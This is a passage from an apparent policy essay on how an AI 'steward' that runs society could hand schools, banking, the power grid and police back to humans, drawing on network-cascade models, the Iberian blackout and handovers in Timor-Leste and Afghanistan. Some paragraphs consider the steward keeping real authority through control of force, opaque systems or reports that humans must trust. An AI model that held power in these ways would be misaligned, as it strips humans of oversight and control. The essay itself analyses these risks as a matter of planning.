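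Neither study suggests that the early stages made people safer drivers once the restrictions ended. *Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure* (Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway, 2010) tested this more directly with police reports from 12 states. It compared the numbers of crashes between two teenagers, between two adults, and between a teenager and an adult to separate how much teenagers drove from how dangerously they drove. The programmes reduced accidents by keeping teenagers off the road, especially at night, and teenagers who had been through them drove no better afterwards.

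Keeping inexperienced drivers off dark roads saves lives, and returning low-stakes domains first could prevent harm in the same way. But few early failures might only mean that humans were making few dangerous decisions. Driving skill is also fairly likely to transfer, because a teenager moves from driving by day to driving by night, while a government would move from running schools to running something quite different.

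New drivers' crash risk typically peaks in the first two or three months after they get a licence and takes about two years to fall to adult levels, according to *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, the plan for a randomised trial. Similarly, the first months of full control over banking might be the most dangerous, even if every earlier stage had gone well.

### Skills that every domain needs

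It is still reasonable to expect some competence to transfer between domains, because every domain needs people to plan spending, report results honestly, hire suitable staff, accept audits and correct mistakes. A government that does these things badly in schools will probably do them badly elsewhere. The Duchess of Atholl made this kind of argument about patronage in schools and the police.

The people who run schools mostly won't be the people who run banks, so much of the competence that carries over would belong to the legislature, courts, newspapers and voters that oversee both. If journalists uncover false exam results and voters remove the minister responsible, that is direct evidence about people who would also be watching the central bank. The studies of doctors and drivers follow individuals, so they leave out this overlap.

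A pilot could measure all five skills, though each might work differently in banking.

| Skill | What a schools pilot could measure | Why banking might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Budgeting | The gap between planned and actual spending | A bank rescue can cost more in a weekend than schools do in a year |
| Honest reporting | How closely official figures match an independent count | Publishing a bank's losses can start a run |
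| Staffing | The share of jobs that go to the best-qualified applicants | Few people can supervise banks, and banks can pay them more |
| Accepting audit | The share of auditors' findings that officials act on within a year | Banks have more money to spend on resisting |
| Correcting errors | The time from the first evidence of a mistake to a change of policy | A delay of six months is tolerable in a syllabus but not in a payments system |

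Honest reporting and responses to audits are probably the easiest to measure, because even a three-year pilot would produce hundreds of figures and findings to check. Error correction is harder to measure. A school board may make only a few serious mistakes in that time, and it may look quick to correct them if the steward has pointed them out.

Evaluators should look at what officials do as well as their procedures. Medical students who followed the same diagnostic method as experts still reached worse diagnoses, and even a badly run ministry can have an audit committee and a published budget. Ability at one general task also doesn't guarantee ability at another. Kenya's education ministry, for example, could hire thousands of contract teachers but was slow to pay those in its pilot.

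Failures in skills such as honest reporting would be better evidence about competence in other domains than successes. A school board that hides poor exam results when little is at stake would probably hide bad loans when much more is. But a board that publishes its poor results has shown only that it is honest when honesty does little harm. No school board has to decide overnight, as a central bank may, whether to reveal that a large bank is close to collapse, knowing that the announcement could cause the collapse.

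## Why security, finance and infrastructure resist a piecemeal return

Central bankers, grid operators and police commanders sometimes have to act before they know what has gone wrong. They may need help from institutions they don't control, and the damage may spread before anyone has time to meet. School boards seldom face such emergencies, so even ten years of well-run schools would leave people's ability to handle them largely untested. Security, finance and infrastructure need that ability most, and they also depend heavily on one another, which is why the dependency table put them in a single cluster.

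### How one bank's losses reach the others

Banks lend to one another, so a bank that can't pay its debts may leave its creditors unable to pay theirs. Economists call this contagion. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) examines which patterns of lending make contagion worse. In its model, each bank owes money to other banks and to senior creditors, such as depositors. When one bank suffers a loss, it must pay its senior creditors first, and the other banks it owes share whatever remains.

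The model compares a ring, in which each bank owes everything to one other bank, with a complete network, in which each bank owes the same amount to every other. When debts between banks are large, the outcome depends on whether the loss exceeds the spare cash in the whole system:

*ε*\* = *n*·(*a* − *v*)

Here *n* is the number of banks, *a* is what each bank's investments bring in, and *v* is what it owes senior creditors.

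Suppose ten banks have $1 billion of spare cash each, so the threshold is $10 billion, and one of them loses $6 billion. It covers $1 billion itself and falls $5 billion short. In the complete network, the other nine banks lose about $0.56 billion each and survive. In the ring, the next bank bears the whole $5 billion, covers $1 billion and passes on the rest. Five banks, including the first, default before the loss is fully absorbed.

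If the loss is $12 billion, the complete network is no safer than the ring. Each of the nine creditors loses about $1.2 billion in the first round, which is more than its spare cash, and all ten banks default. If the banks were split into two groups of five with almost no links between them, only the group that took the loss would fail. But depositors and other senior creditors would lose $7 billion instead of $2 billion, because fewer banks would share the loss.

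A human central bank could therefore handle many small failures well because the links between banks absorbed the losses. That record would be weak evidence of what would happen when a loss exceeded the threshold and the same links spread it. The model also leaves out panic and rescues. In a real crisis, officials may have to decide whether to lend to a bank before they know whether it is insolvent or only short of cash.

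Ireland's 2010 crisis shows how losses can spread beyond banks. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland needed large bailouts, and then the Irish state needed one too, as The Irish Times recalled in *Irish banks pass tests but markets unlikely to be moved*. A government can help absorb its banks' losses, but only up to a point. British banks had £140 billion at risk in the Irish economy, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank’s stress test* (2010).

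### When two networks depend on each other

Failures can also spread between different kinds of infrastructure. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) describes a power station whose failure shuts down the computer servers it supplies. Those servers control other power stations, which then shut down, and the blackout eventually covers more than half the system.

The physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues developed a simple model of such cascades, which *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains. Every node in network A depends on one node in network B, and the reverse. A cascade has four steps:

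1. Some nodes in A fail at random.
2. Other nodes in A lose their connection to the main body of the network and stop working.
3. The partners of all these nodes in B fail.
4. This cuts off more nodes in B, whose partners in A then fail, and the process repeats until nothing more changes.

Suppose each network's links are random, with an average of *k* per node, and a share *p* of the nodes survives the first step. The share *S* still working at the end then satisfies

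*S* = *p*·(1 − e^(−*kS*))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the part that still works. It is squared because a node and its partner both need such a link. For a single network, the formula is the same without the square. With four links per node, the results are:

| Nodes that fail at first | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
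|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

Unlike a single network, which declines gradually, the interdependent pair collapses abruptly. An operator who had seen the pair survive a 38 per cent loss would have little reason to expect a further one per cent to stop everything. Experience with single networks can also mislead designers. A few highly connected hubs usually make a single network more robust to random failures, but *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009) finds that greater variation in the number of links per node makes interdependent networks more fragile.

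Real systems depend on each other less than those in the model do, because a server may have batteries and a power station may have several control links. The model is better evidence that collapse can be sudden than of the size of failure needed to cause it.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single cause.

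The main problem was voltage. Operators control it partly with reactive power, which moves back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. Equipment can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power or raise it by supplying more.

Shortly after noon, power flows across the grid began to oscillate. Spanish operators reduced exports to France and switched on 11 more transmission lines, as *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) describes. This calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines can supply reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. The grid then collapsed in less than 90 seconds.

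| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts and absorbed less reactive power, so the voltage rose |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, removing 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces disconnected, removing 928 megawatts |
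| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to neighbouring countries disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stopped carrying power |

Each disconnection protected local equipment but raised the voltage elsewhere. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that the Granada transformer, for example, had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power before it disconnected. The paper cites the investigators' finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. About 42 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was still disconnected at 12:32, and operators had no time to switch it on by hand.

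The automatic emergency plans worked as designed but failed. They cut off customers, which is meant to correct a shortage of generation, but the problem was voltage, and the lost demand helped push it higher.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost power, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. The blackout disrupted railways, traffic signals and telecommunications. Some power companies then lost their voice links, which slowed the restart. The collapse spread within the grid, but during the recovery, power and communications depended on each other much as in Buldyrev's model.

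Different organisations had made many of the decisions that mattered long before that day. Spanish rules allowed the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts but required some plants to stay connected only up to that voltage. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. The rules also required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage.

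Humans can govern some events this fast by setting rules and installing automatic devices in advance. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the recommended fixes as already technically feasible. But people have to foresee the type of failure. No European blackout had happened this way before, and investigators took almost eleven months to explain what the operators had faced for a minute and a half.

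### Force and what it depends on

Police and armed forces need electricity for their radios, a working payment system for wages and supplies, and communication networks to receive orders. A blackout that stops traffic signals and telephones gives the police more to do and fewer ways to coordinate.

Like every returned domain, banking and the grid depend in turn on force, because someone may have to enforce an order to close an insolvent bank or disconnect a dangerous power station. If the steward keeps control of force, humans hold their other powers only as long as the steward respects them. If a human faction seized control of force instead, it could suspend the legislature and end every handback at once.

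Returning the grid also puts the steward's right of re-entry at risk in every domain. The steward presumably runs on data centres, so a nationwide blackout could disable it just when humans needed it to rescue hospitals or banks. It could keep its own power stations, but humans would then lack control over part of the infrastructure that matters most.

### Preparedness scores and stress tests

Planners can't start an epidemic or a bank run to see how humans cope, so they might rely on measures of readiness. A real crisis soon tested two such measures.

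The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with higher scores tended to report more COVID-19 deaths per million by July 2020, with a correlation of 0.31. After adjustment for other factors, the score did not significantly predict deaths. Each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths.

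The raw comparison was unfair to well-prepared countries, which tend to have older populations and count deaths more fully. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that high-income countries recorded about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent.

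An earlier study of 183 countries, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), compared the index with estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number. The correlation was weak before adjusting for age (+0.11) and negative afterwards (−0.39), so better-prepared countries seemed to have fewer excess deaths. This remained true after adjusting for income, but not when using excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. The main analysis also used the 2021 edition of the index, so it did not cleanly test a forecast made before the pandemic.

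The index may partly measure wealth and general state capacity. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* that higher scores went with lower excess mortality across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, although a real effect is also harder to detect in smaller groups.

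Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues also report figures for individual parts of the index, which are more useful for planning a handback. Government effectiveness correlated at −0.60 with age-adjusted excess deaths, compared with −0.12 for rehearsing emergency plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations. These figures don't adjust for wealth, but they fit the idea that some general competence carries over between domains. They also suggest that a planner could learn little from whether officials had held the right exercises.

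The timing of an evaluation also matters. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with deaths per person in major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52), but by July 2021 they tended to have fewer (−0.55). Someone who judged the index after the first wave would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who waited a year.

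The European bank stress tests of July 2010 failed more plainly in Ireland's case. Regulators estimated each bank's losses in a renewed recession with a government debt shock, and required it to have capital worth at least 6 per cent of its risk-adjusted assets afterwards. The Irish Times reported in *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests* that only seven of 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion, while some analysts had expected up to €90 billion.

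Bank of Ireland passed the stress tests with €933 million to spare and AIB with €352 million, the newspaper reported in *Bank shares rise on stress tests*. AIB's pass assumed it would raise another €7.4 billion, according to *Bank of Ireland and AIB make the cut*. By the end of November, both banks were waiting for bailouts.

Two bad results among 91 don't show how often such tests fail, and these tests measured banks' capital rather than officials' competence. But the regulators chose the scenario, counted money that AIB had yet to raise, and wanted the results to reassure investors. For similar reasons, a legislature eager to complete a handback could easily make its test too lenient.

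### One at a time or all together

If the steward returns security, finance and infrastructure one at a time, humans remain dependent on it at every stage. A human central bank would need the steward's grid to settle payments and its police to shut down a fraudulent bank. In a crisis, humans and the steward would have to coordinate quickly. The Duchess of Atholl doubted that the police and army in India could do this under separate authorities. Changing the order doesn't remove the problem, because if the police and army come back last, humans control everything else only as long as the steward allows it, and if they come back first, humans command an army whose pay and electricity the steward controls.

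Returning all three together would remove these boundaries, but it would be the largest step in the handback, and an untested one. Suppose each domain, when run by humans, has an independent 2 per cent chance of serious failure each year. While humans run only one, the steward can stop a failure from spreading. Once they run all three, the chance of at least one failure is about 6 per cent a year. If half of those failures spread to the other domains, the chance of a general collapse is about 3 per cent a year, or 26 per cent over ten years. Separate trials might help planners estimate the 2 per cent, but planners would learn almost nothing from them about how often failures would spread without the steward.

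Divided control can work for a long time, however. Greenland has run its own electricity for decades while Denmark has kept the police, defence and monetary policy. Greenland's towns have separate power systems, which makes this easier than dividing control of a continental grid. Ireland supervised its own banks while the European Central Bank set interest rates for the whole euro area. This worked in ordinary times, but in the 2010 crisis Ireland needed outside help.

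Dependence on an aligned steward is probably less dangerous at first than a general collapse, because people can end the dependence later but may not recover from a collapse. But the longer they wait, the more skill they may lose. Even a gradual return ends with a step that no earlier stage has fully tested, when humans first run all three domains without the steward as a backup.

### Systems rebuilt for a faster operator

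The steward may also have rebuilt these domains to run at speeds humans can't manage. An operator who reacts quickly needs less room for error:

safety margin = speed at which the problem grows × time needed to react

Suppose the voltage on a 400-kilovolt grid rises by 1 kilovolt a second. A steward that reacts in a tenth of a second needs a margin of 0.1 kilovolts. A human who takes three minutes to decide and switch on a shunt reactor to lower the voltage would need a margin of 180 kilovolts, which no such grid could provide. Humans would have to rely on automatic devices, and if only the steward understood how those devices worked, it would keep much of the real authority over the grid.

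Banks could have the same problem. A steward that can instantly move money to any bank in difficulty has little reason to let spare cash sit idle. In the earlier example, cutting each bank's spare cash from $1 billion to $0.2 billion would lower the threshold for a general collapse from $10 billion to $2 billion. The $6 billion loss that the complete network once absorbed would now bring down all ten banks.

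If the steward restored spare capacity before handing back control, people would pay for idle power equipment and idle cash while they still had no control.

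## Ways to test human government of interdependent domains

Running schools well is weak evidence that humans can run banks, so planners need ways to test people on banking itself. Returning the central bank to human control for a trial period might not settle the question either. If a serious crisis strikes in one year out of 15, there is a 71 per cent chance that none will occur during a five-year trial. Five other methods could help, though each leaves something untested.

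| Method | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated crises | Speed, and coordination between domains | Behaviour when losses are real, and crises nobody imagined |
| Shadow running, in which humans decide on paper alongside the steward | Judgement on real events | Coping with the results of one's own mistakes |
| Return by place | Local decisions with real consequences | National services that every place relies on |
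| Return by function | One kind of decision, such as closing failed banks | Trade-offs between functions |
| Loosening the links first | Running a simpler, more separate version of the domain | Running the tightly linked original |

### Simulated crises

A simulation lets humans run the banks, the grid and the police at once without endangering anyone. A steward could make it much more realistic than the exercises governments hold now by modelling how millions of customers and firms would react. The steward might still misjudge how people panic, because after a long and capable stewardship there would be few recent bank runs to learn from.

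Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues found a weak link between rehearsing emergency plans and pandemic deaths, which is not encouraging. But their study doesn't show whether doing well in an exercise predicts doing well in a crisis, because a country can hold an exercise and do badly in it.

An exercise can also predict a failure without preventing it. In July 2004, Louisiana officials rehearsed their response to a hypothetical hurricane that flooded New Orleans and stranded many residents without cars. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later and stranded tens of thousands of people. Such a prediction would still be useful to an AI steward, which could delay a handback until officials had fixed the problem.

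Surprise probably makes a simulation more informative. The test of Boeing 747 pilots found a serious weakness because the researchers skewed an instrument without telling anyone. Officials who know that an exercise will simulate a bank run can prepare for it in ways they couldn't for a real one.

### Shadow running

A shadow committee of humans makes decisions about real events, but only the steward's decisions take effect, so the committee's mistakes harm nobody. This also means evaluators never see what the committee's decisions would have led to. If they mark the committee down for disagreeing with the steward, they measure agreement rather than good judgement. If they ask the steward what would have happened, they have to trust its answer.

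Human judges could reduce this problem by rating both decisions without knowing who made which. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Modifying Receivership Transition Plan* describes a similar check of California's prison inspectors. State inspectors and court-appointed experts assessed medical care at the same prison in double-blind evaluations. Their detailed findings differed, but both groups judged the care inadequate. The experts thought the inspectors' method could probably identify clearly good or clearly bad care, but were less sure about prisons in between. Judges of a shadow central bank would presumably also find close decisions hard to rate.

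Shadow running also hides how mistakes build up. Suppose a committee's choices would let inflation drift from its target by an extra 0.2 percentage points each quarter. In a shadow run, each error looks small because the steward brings inflation back to target before the committee meets again. If the committee had real control, inflation could be 1.6 points off target after two years, and the committee would also have to deal with angry voters and worried lenders.

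### Return by place: Timor-Leste

Returning a domain in one place at a time gives people real authority while limiting how many others their mistakes can hurt. Timor-Leste's police got their powers back this way. A United Nations mission had taken over law enforcement in 2006, after a political crisis in which the police leadership collapsed. In May 2009 the mission and the government agreed to return one district or specialist unit at a time, using four criteria:

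- the police could respond appropriately to local security problems
- more than 80 per cent of officers held full certification
- the police had enough vehicles, radios and other supplies
- the local force was stable as an institution.

Timor-Leste's police first resumed control in Lautém, in the east. By May 2010, they had resumed control of six of the 13 districts and three of the 12 units, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 May 2010 from the Secretary-General* (2010). Those districts did not include the capital, Dili, which accounted for about half of reported crime. The police took charge of all operations on 27 March 2011, and crime stayed low. Joint assessments had found that 12 districts and nine units met the criteria, and the government promised to fix the remaining gaps later, as the United Nations (2011) reported.

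The assessments behind this apparent success were easy to pass. Crisis Group's *Handing Back Responsibility to Timor-Leste's Police* (2009) describes teams that spent a week in each district and announced their station visits in advance. A senior UN official compared the required standard to a D grade. One team recommended returning Viqueque even though nobody had ever trained its officers to investigate crimes. Human rights officers who took part in the assessments never recommended a return.

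The report's more basic objection is that the Timorese police had never really given up control. The UN had nominally returned three police posts in Dili in 2008, but eighteen months later some of the international officers in command there didn't know about the return. If local officers were already running most operations, low crime after the formal return was partly evidence about an arrangement that had existed for years. An AI steward would presumably have much firmer control before a handover, so its departure would change more.

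Sharing control also let each side leave difficult work to the other. After police gunfire outside a party killed a popular musician, the national commander told his officers in Dili to "step back" and let the UN police lead, the International Crisis Group reports. Even after March 2011, more than a thousand UN officers remained to train and support the local force. The UN handed over full responsibility only in October 2012, after the Timorese police provided security for peaceful elections, according to Rappler. Those elections were a better test than the week-long visits because the police had to keep order across the whole country.

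### Return by place: Afghanistan

NATO transferred responsibility for security to Afghan forces in five batches of districts, called tranches, between 2011 and 2014. A joint board considered whether Afghan forces could manage with less help, how safe the area was, how well local government worked, and whether NATO could adjust its own forces as the threat fell. These criteria favoured safer districts, but the order followed them only loosely. President Hamid Karzai reportedly wanted the first tranche to balance ethnic groups and regions, so it included districts that the board had not recommended. *Security Transitions* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2021) finds that the more violent districts did not consistently come later, although the third and fifth tranches were more violent than the ones just before them.

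Fetzer and colleagues combined military records of attacks with surveys of about 370,000 people. After Afghan forces took responsibility for a district, events with casualties fell by about 0.12 standard deviations, and residents said they felt safer. NATO troops stayed nearby to advise and support. Once they closed their bases, violence rose by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, which more than cancelled the improvement.

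NATO might have closed bases first where it expected calm, which would hide the effect of leaving. Bases far from the ten main military airports tended to close earlier for logistical reasons, so the researchers estimated the effect from the part of the timing that distance explained.

Their explanation is that the Taliban were lying low. NATO couldn't directly observe how strong the Taliban were compared with Afghan forces, so it judged by the level of violence. But the Taliban would stay quiet if they were weak, because they had to, or if they were strong, so that NATO would leave. Commanders could therefore learn almost nothing from the calm. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers found no sign that extra NATO support explained the early calm, but could not rule out that the Taliban simply wanted to speed up the withdrawal.

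Even without insurgents, other people could have reasons to behave well during a trial. Banks might lend cautiously while the steward could still resume supervising them, then take large risks once it couldn't. Evaluators should therefore look for risks that are building up, as well as counting failures.

The early tranches showed that security could worsen as soon as foreign troops left, even where the formal transfer had gone well. That was some warning of August 2021, when Afghan forces collapsed and the Taliban took the country. But Afghan forces kept fighting for years after 2014 with American air support, so no one could have predicted from the early results when those forces would fail, or how fast.

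SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for spending in Afghanistan, called the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors the single most important factor in the collapse, because Afghan forces still couldn't sustain themselves, VOA reported. Air University's *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force* places more emphasis on how the Afghan forces were designed. The United States had built an Afghan army that, like its own, relied on air power, but not an Afghan air force that could maintain its aircraft unaided. SIGAR's interim report also cites corruption and the exclusion of Afghan officials from the talks between the United States and the Taliban, according to Norcal Public Media's *Why Afghanistan's forces fell immediately after the U.S. left*. The Afghan government also realised only four months before the withdrawal that its military had no capacity to supply itself.

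The withdrawal best explains the timing of the collapse, while the design and the corruption help explain why Afghan forces couldn't adapt. Aircraft maintenance and supply were national services, so returning districts one at a time never tested them. NATO could have learned more by suspending its support for them everywhere for a month while it could still restore it. A steward could do the same with its financial forecasts or emergency loans.

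### Return by function: Newark and California

New Jersey took over Newark's public schools in 1995 and later returned control by area of management, using a scored review. The elected school board regained control in early 2018, and the state gave final approval for full local control from July 2020. The Bloustein Local Government Research Center's *Transition Plan for the Return of Local Control to Newark Public Schools* reports perfect scores in every category of the final review, which covered governance, financial management, teaching and staff training.

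Scoring each area separately shows officials what to fix. But the reviewer evaluated documents the district had provided, and an adequate district and an excellent one can both get full marks in every category. Separate scores may also miss decisions that involve several areas. Closing a half-empty school, for example, saves money but moves teachers and disrupts lessons, and someone has to decide whether the savings are worth it.

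California combined return by function with return by place. In 2005 a federal court found that the state couldn't repair its prison medical system and put it under a receiver, a manager who answers to the court. Starting in 2012, the receiver returned some functions, including prison construction and the units that escort prisoners to appointments. He found no reason to take either back, which the court treated as some evidence that the state was becoming more capable.

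In March 2015 the US District Court for the Northern District of California told the receiver to consider returning medical care to the state one prison at a time, after each inspection. He had to review every return at least monthly and could revoke it. Prisoners' lawyers could inspect each prison for a further year. Once the state had everything back and had then gone a year without a revocation, the court would presume that the reforms would last.

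The receiver returned health care at Folsom State Prison to the state first, in July 2015, after inspectors rated it adequate, according to Correctional News' *California Regains Oversight of Folsom State Prison*. Experts still saw problems at the second prison, so the receiver and the state compromised by agreeing to check again in about six months, the Manteca Bulletin's *California regains control of second prison's health care* reports. Kelso's (2026) *Notice of Filing of Receiver's Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report* states that by June 2026 the receiver had returned care at 31 prisons, three of which had since closed, and still controlled it at three others. More than eleven years after the order, the final one-year test has not begun.

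The inspections did not settle every decision. The receiver returned the California Health Care Facility in March 2026, in the same four-month period that its final inspection report rated care inadequate on both main measures. The order lets him consider other data too, so this was not necessarily a mistake, but a pass mark that the examiner can set aside gives the public little assurance. The receiver had also run medical care at ten prisons where court experts found none adequate in 2013. A steward is much less likely than the receiver to fail the standard it sets for humans.

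Regaining control of one function didn't keep the state from losing another. In September 2025, when most medical care was back under state control, a federal court appointed a second receiver to run mental health care in the same prisons, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). The California case is only loosely comparable to a handback, because the courts were enforcing a constitutional minimum on a state that had violated it. But it shows how long a cautious, revocable return can take.

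### Loosening the links first

A steward could rebuild the grid so that each region can disconnect and run on its own, and reorganise banks so that one can fail without ruining the rest. Humans could then take over one region or one bank at a time, and their mistakes would mostly affect only that region or bank.

In California's prisons, the quality of medical care depended on how many people the state locked up. A three-judge federal court found in 2009 that overcrowding was the main cause of inadequate care and ordered the state to reduce the crowding. The prison population fell from more than 160,000 in 2006 to about 86,000 in 2026, according to the Prison Law Office's *Plata v. Newsom*. Better doctors alone might never have made care adequate while the prisons stayed so full.

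But separation is expensive. Suppose a grid has five regions, and the largest power station in each produces 1,000 megawatts. If the regions run separately, each needs 1,000 megawatts in reserve in case that station fails, or 5,000 in total. If they share power and only one station fails at a time, 1,000 megawatts is enough for all five. Separating banks also has a cost, which depositors bore in the earlier ten-bank example.

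The results also stop being useful if the steward later reconnects everything. Operators who have kept five isolated regions running have not shown that they can stop a fault from spreading across a continental grid. Permanent separation avoids this problem but costs more, so planners have to decide whether a system that humans can reliably run is worth the extra money. A cheaper compromise is to keep the regions connected but let human operators disconnect one for a few hours on a night of low demand, then for a weekend, and later in the middle of winter.

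### Too much too soon

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, in *Capability Traps*, warn against "premature load bearing", or demanding so much of an institution so early that its abilities weaken or collapse. Their book *Building State Capability* compares this to sending a heavy load across a chasm on a string, which loses both the load and the string. People can instead shoot a thread across and use it to pull a string, then a rope, and finally a steel cable before they send the load.

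Tax collection shows how the damage could happen. High rates and complicated rules give taxpayers more reason to offer bribes and officials more reason to accept them. Beyond some point, officials make private deals instead of applying the rules, and the old discipline is hard to restore. In Kenya and Pakistan, the import duty that officials collected rose with the official rate until that rate reached about 60 per cent, then stopped rising.

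The book also compares how long a construction permit should take under each country's rules with how long firms said it took. Firms reported an average of 47 days where following the rules would take more than 300, and 58 days where it would take fewer than 200. The strictness of the rules apparently had little bearing on what officials did. Both comparisons show rules that an institution lacked the ability to enforce, but neither shows officials losing an ability they once had, which is the more serious part of the theory.

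If the theory is right, the size of each step matters a great deal. Suppose a central bank can handle a workload of 50, and full control would require 100. Its ability grows by 10 per cent a year if its workload is at most 20 per cent above what it can handle, and falls by 20 per cent a year if the workload is heavier. If the bank takes full control at once, its ability falls to 40 after one year and 32 after two. If its workload instead grows along with its ability, it can take full control after six years.

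Too little responsibility is also harmful. *Building State Capability* argues that organisations learn through trial and error, as people do when learning to ride a bicycle. The UN kept control of Timor-Leste's police for two years after independence in 2002, and Crisis Group thinks this left police leaders unprepared for the 2006 crisis. Planners therefore need to watch for early signs of overload, such as a growing gap between what officials report and what surprise inspections find.

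### A sequence for banking and payments

The methods work better together because one can test what another misses. Before the sequence below begins, the steward would restore banks' spare cash and make sure each region's payments could run separately. The durations and thresholds are illustrative.

| Step | What humans do | Pass condition | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation, one year | Handle 20 surprise crises involving banks, power and police | Contain at least 18 | With fewer than 14, retrain before trying again |
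| 2. Shadow running, two years | Decide interest rates, emergency loans and bank closures on paper | Blind judges accept 95 per cent of decisions, including every emergency loan | After two decisions that judges think would have caused a bank run, go back to step 1 |
| 3. Small banks, three years | Supervise and close small banks in regions chosen by lot | Insured depositors get their money within a week of every failure | If losses spread to a bank outside the trial, the steward takes supervision back |
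| 4. Payments, one year | Run national payments alone for a day, then a week, then a month | Settle 99.9 per cent of payments on time in the full month | If payments stop for four hours, the steward steps in and the trial returns to the previous length |
| 5. Revocable control, five years | Run all of banking, with no help from the steward in the last two years | Meet published targets for inflation and payments in those two years, and pass step 1 again | If payments stop for more than 24 hours, the steward takes over for up to a year |
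| 6. Final authority | Govern banking with no right of re-entry | The legislature votes to accept, and humans control the power and police that banks need | The legislature can ask for help by public vote, and each request expires after 90 days |

The pass mark in step 1 is fairly demanding. If the crises are independent, a committee that contains 95 per cent of crises on average will pass about 92 per cent of the time, and one that contains only 70 per cent will pass less than 4 per cent of the time. A committee that contains 14 to 17 of the 20 crises would face another 20.

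Step 3 comes before national payments because small banks fail more often than payments systems. Officials can therefore learn from real losses while other banks' spare cash can still absorb them. Step 4 increases the load gradually and tests the national service, which a region-by-region handover would not do. In step 5, inspectors would also track risky lending, in case banks were behaving well only until the steward lost its right to return.

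The sequence takes at least twelve years, but officials practise throughout, so they should lose less skill than they would during an ordinary delay. It can't finish before humans control the grid and the police, because until then the central bank would still depend on the steward.
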